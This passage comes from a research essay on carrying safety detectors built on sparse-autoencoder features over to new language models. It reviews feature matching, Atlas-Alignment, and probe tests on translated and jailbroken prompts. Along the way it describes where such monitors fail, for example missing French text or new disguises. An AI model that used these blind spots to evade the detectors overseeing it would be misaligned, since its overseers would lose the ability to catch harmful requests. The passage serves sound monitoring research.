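| Removes patients' names from a report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any weight $w$ on the new feature gives both answers a penalty of $w$. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, the weight with the smallest average squared error is 5, which is wrong by 5 points for both. If privacy answers are nine times as common, the best weight is 1, and concealment is barely penalized. A threshold or a curve doesn't help either, because the feature has the same value in both cases. De Blanc's map would average the two old values, as it did for the middle of the corridor.

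But the new model's activations may still distinguish the concepts, even though its dictionary merges them. In that case, a larger dictionary or a classifier trained on the activations could recover the distinction. Other features, such as ones for auditors and patients, might also separate these two answers, but a rule built on them would fail when someone conceals information from a patient.

### Rules that use ten features

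Many useful rules would combine several concepts. If a rule uses ten features and each independently has a 90% chance of being matched correctly, the chance that all ten matches are correct is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. For the whole rule to have a 90% chance, each match would need about a 99% chance of being correct.

Matches are unlikely to fail independently, though, because a badly trained dictionary, a poor map between the models or a topic missing from the training text would spoil many at once. Li's results fit this, since the share of pairs that passed differed so much between settings. The table compares three cases in which every feature has the same 90% chance of a correct match. In the middle row, matches fail 2.5% of the time in four out of five new models and 40% of the time in the fifth.

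| How failures occur | All ten correct | At least eight correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 93% | Over 99.99% |
| Mostly in one model out of five | 62% | 83% | Over 99.99% |
| All together or not at all | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In every row, one match in ten fails on average. Grouping the failures helps a rule that needs all ten features but hurts a rule that can tolerate two errors. It most hurts an alarm that uses ten features as backups for one another. All ten fail about once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they fail together. Backup features therefore add little protection unless they would fail for different reasons.

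A GPT-2 feature has, on average, a 75% chance of reappearing in a second dictionary. If features reappear independently, the chance that ten randomly chosen features all reappear is about 6%. Selecting features that reappear in at least 95% of dictionaries would raise that chance to at least about 60%. Both figures are for dictionaries of the same model, so the chance should be lower when matching features in another model.

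### Atlas-Alignment

*Atlas-Alignment* comes closest to testing re-anchoring as an operator would practise it. Its "Concept Atlas" is a public SAE with about 16,000 labelled features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The method connects a new model to these labels without training an SAE on it:

1. Run 500,000 sentences through both models. For each sentence, record the highest activation of every Gemma feature and of every unit in the new model. Comparing whole sentences avoids the problem of different tokenizers.
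2. Fit an orthogonal map between the two tables, as McCann did between two Pythia models.
3. Choose the labelled Gemma features for a concept and translate them into a direction in the new model, for use in searching or steering.

In a demonstration close to the operator's problem, the researchers combined Gemma features about secrets and deception and translated the combination into Llama 3.1 8B. The translation pointed to two units in layer 12 that encode related concepts, and it also steered the chat version of Llama towards text about secrets and deception.

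To measure how well individual features transfer, they translated 100 random Gemma features and used each translated direction to rank 500,000 new sentences. Across GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, a sentence that activated the original feature ranked above one that didn't 80–86% of the time (the AUC, for which chance is 50%). Average precision, which is higher when the top of the ranking contains fewer sentences that didn't activate the feature, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking.

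These results are good enough for exploring a new model but poor for raising alarms, particularly about a rare concept. Suppose half of a detector's warnings are correct when 4.6% of sentences contain the concept. If the concept is a hundred times rarer and the detector is otherwise equally accurate, only about 1% of its warnings will be correct.

Finding a given concept's unit in the new model worked much better. The researchers wrote example sentences for units of a Llama layer, passed them through the Gemma atlas and translated the result back to Llama. The correct unit nearly always ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. However, they tested only 454 units, all with reliable descriptions and examples that activated them well. The stated chance level of 0.015 is also consistent with ranking 454 candidates, not the many thousands of units in the layer. Searching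 a whole layer for a vague concept would be harder for an operator.

For steering, they compared translated directions with ones computed in Llama itself from examples of ten broad topics, such as gardening and video games. The score is the share of the possible increase in on-topic text at the best steering strength:

| Llama layer | Llama's own direction | Translated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
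| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 |

On average, translation kept about 85% of the effect. It did worst in the middle layers, where steering worked best. The method also needs little data, since 50,000 sentences gave nearly the same ranking quality as 500,000. But the test sentences came from the same collection as the ones used to fit the map, so these results don't show how well a translated detector would work on unusual inputs.

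### SAE-based detectors on shifted data

Tests within a single model are useful because a feature that misses unusual inputs in its own model would still miss them after a perfect transfer. Researchers usually compare an *SAE probe*, a classifier that uses the strengths of a few features, with an ordinary linear probe that uses the raw activations. SAE probes could plausibly cope better with new kinds of text, since a few meaningful features leave less room for learning accidental patterns.

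Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found the opposite. They collected 113 classification tasks and made or borrowed shifted versions of eight, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the shifted data, ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B generally beat SAE probes. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French, and it did not fire on the French translation of the phrase.

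This could easily mislead someone who matches features. If the new model's feature also responds only to English, the two features will match very well, but the new alarm will miss French as the old one did. If the old feature covered French and the new one doesn't, a comparison on English text won't show the difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed features that looked irrelevant to the task. In two tasks this raised the AUC by only 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the shift had lowered it, so most of the problem lay in the relevant features.

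In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for harmful intent in a user's request, a concept much closer to the operator's. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with *jailbreaks* (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), and tested the probes on different prompts and jailbreaks, including harmless requests that looked harmful. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. Combinations of several features did nearly as well as the ordinary probe on familiar data but worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

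Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on shifted data, so an operator who checked only familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss. The researchers also say harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many features to express it. The comparison may slightly favour the ordinary probe, because they first used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts.

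Some results favor SAE probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes SAE probes that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to an AI agent. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probes kept much more of their accuracy than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed them. Goodfire suggests that its results may differ from earlier work because the task labels single tokens instead of whole prompts, much of the text is Japanese, and the SAE had only eight times as many features as the model has dimensions, compared with about 32 times in most earlier tests. A smaller dictionary should split concepts less. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found that SAE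 probes beat ordinary ones when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text.

Pooling may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features in this way, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on about 20% of datasets instead of 2%. This fell to about 9% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from many tokens. Personal data, such as names and addresses, is also more concrete than harmful intent, so a dictionary is more likely to have good features for it.

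Unusual inputs can also combine familiar concepts in new ways. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested this on artificial data. For example, concept A might appear only with B in training and only with C in the test, so a detector that relied on B would fail. Both SAEs and linear probes did badly. A slower method that searches for the best feature strengths for each activation reached about 97% accuracy when it had the true dictionary. With the SAE's dictionary it was hardly better than the SAE, so the learned directions were the main problem.

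Linear probes work poorly because many concepts share few dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, needs about 920 dimensions for a nonlinear method to recover them and about 20,000 for a linear one. A typical model has around 4,000. Their tests on real models did not include new combinations of concepts, so it's unclear how often this problem occurs in practice. The estimate is still a reason not to assume that the near-perfect linear probe for harmful intent will catch every new disguise.

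### Stable features and rare concepts

The best argument for re-anchoring is Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the GPT-2 features most likely to have a counterpart also account for most of the model's computation. A rule about a text's language, its topic or whether it contains code could probably rely on such features.

Safety rules often concern rare concepts, whose features tend to vary more between seeds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that this instability limits any claim based on individual features. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from highly stable features and trained it further, some features became less stable, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

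An operator can find out early whether a rule depends on unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize these features from their decoder directions alone. It worked about as well on a dictionary trained from another seed as on the original dictionary, with an F1 score of around 0.7. The classifier is too inaccurate to approve individual features, but it could show which ones need checking against several retrained dictionaries.

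Even a stable feature may not be the concept the operator wants, and some concepts may be missing from every dictionary, which would leave a rule about them with no feature to transfer to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in an artificial test. Song and colleagues got far better results on smaller artificial problems, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

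### Other ways to anchor a rule

One alternative is to attach the rule to a *subspace*, the space spanned by a group of features, instead of to a single feature. In the earlier compass example, a rule that reads the bearing directly from the plane would work with both dictionaries, even though none of their features match. A map between two models, however, has to preserve both the plane and the directions within it. If the map turns the plane by 90 degrees, a rule for north will fire on east or west.

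*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer small subspaces. It proves that a learned rule carries over to new data if the rule and the truth both depend only on one subspace and the old and new data are distributed alike within it, even if everything outside the subspace changes. Applying the old rule to a new model's translated activations is a similar case, because the coordinates are the ones the rule was learned in but the data are somewhat different. But an unusual request may also differ inside the subspace, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

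Finding the right subspace is also difficult. The subspace that GPT-2's unstable features share between seeds has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of the model's 768, which is far too broad to identify one concept. Researchers would need a small group of features for each concept, but existing methods for finding such groups are unreliable on real models.

The operator could instead keep a set of labelled examples and train a new detector on each model. This avoids matching, and it handles features that split or merge as long as the new model's activations contain the distinction. Chen and colleagues compared reusing a classifier with refitting it when they moved an SAE from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m. They selected the 1 to 50 features that best separated two classes in the smaller model. The transferred features beat random ones on most of the eight datasets with the classifier's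 original weights, and after refitting on the larger model they did almost as well as features from that model's own SAE.

An advantage of labelled text is that its meaning doesn't depend on any model's features. De Blanc discusses a similar way to avoid ontological crises, which is to define an agent's goal by what it observes, because its possible observations stay the same when its world model changes. De Blanc rejects this for goals, since observations are only a proxy for what the programmers want and the agent may learn to manipulate them. A labelled set has a related weakness, since it defines the concept only through the cases someone thought to include, which may not cover new disguises or languages.

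A shared dictionary fixed in advance, such as the frozen version of SharedSAE, would let the operator's rule refer to the same feature number in every model. But the dictionary would lack any concept that was missing when it was frozen, and any concepts it had merged into one feature would stay merged for every model attached later. The new model's encoder still needs testing on unusual inputs.

For the operator's rare and loosely defined concept, refitting on labelled examples looks like the safest of these options, mainly because an ordinary probe did so well at detecting harmful intent. Matching can still reduce the work involved. People can use the old feature to search a large collection of text for likely requests to hide information, then check those labels before training the new detector. They should add examples that the old feature missed, such as requests in other languages, so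 that the new detector doesn't miss them too.
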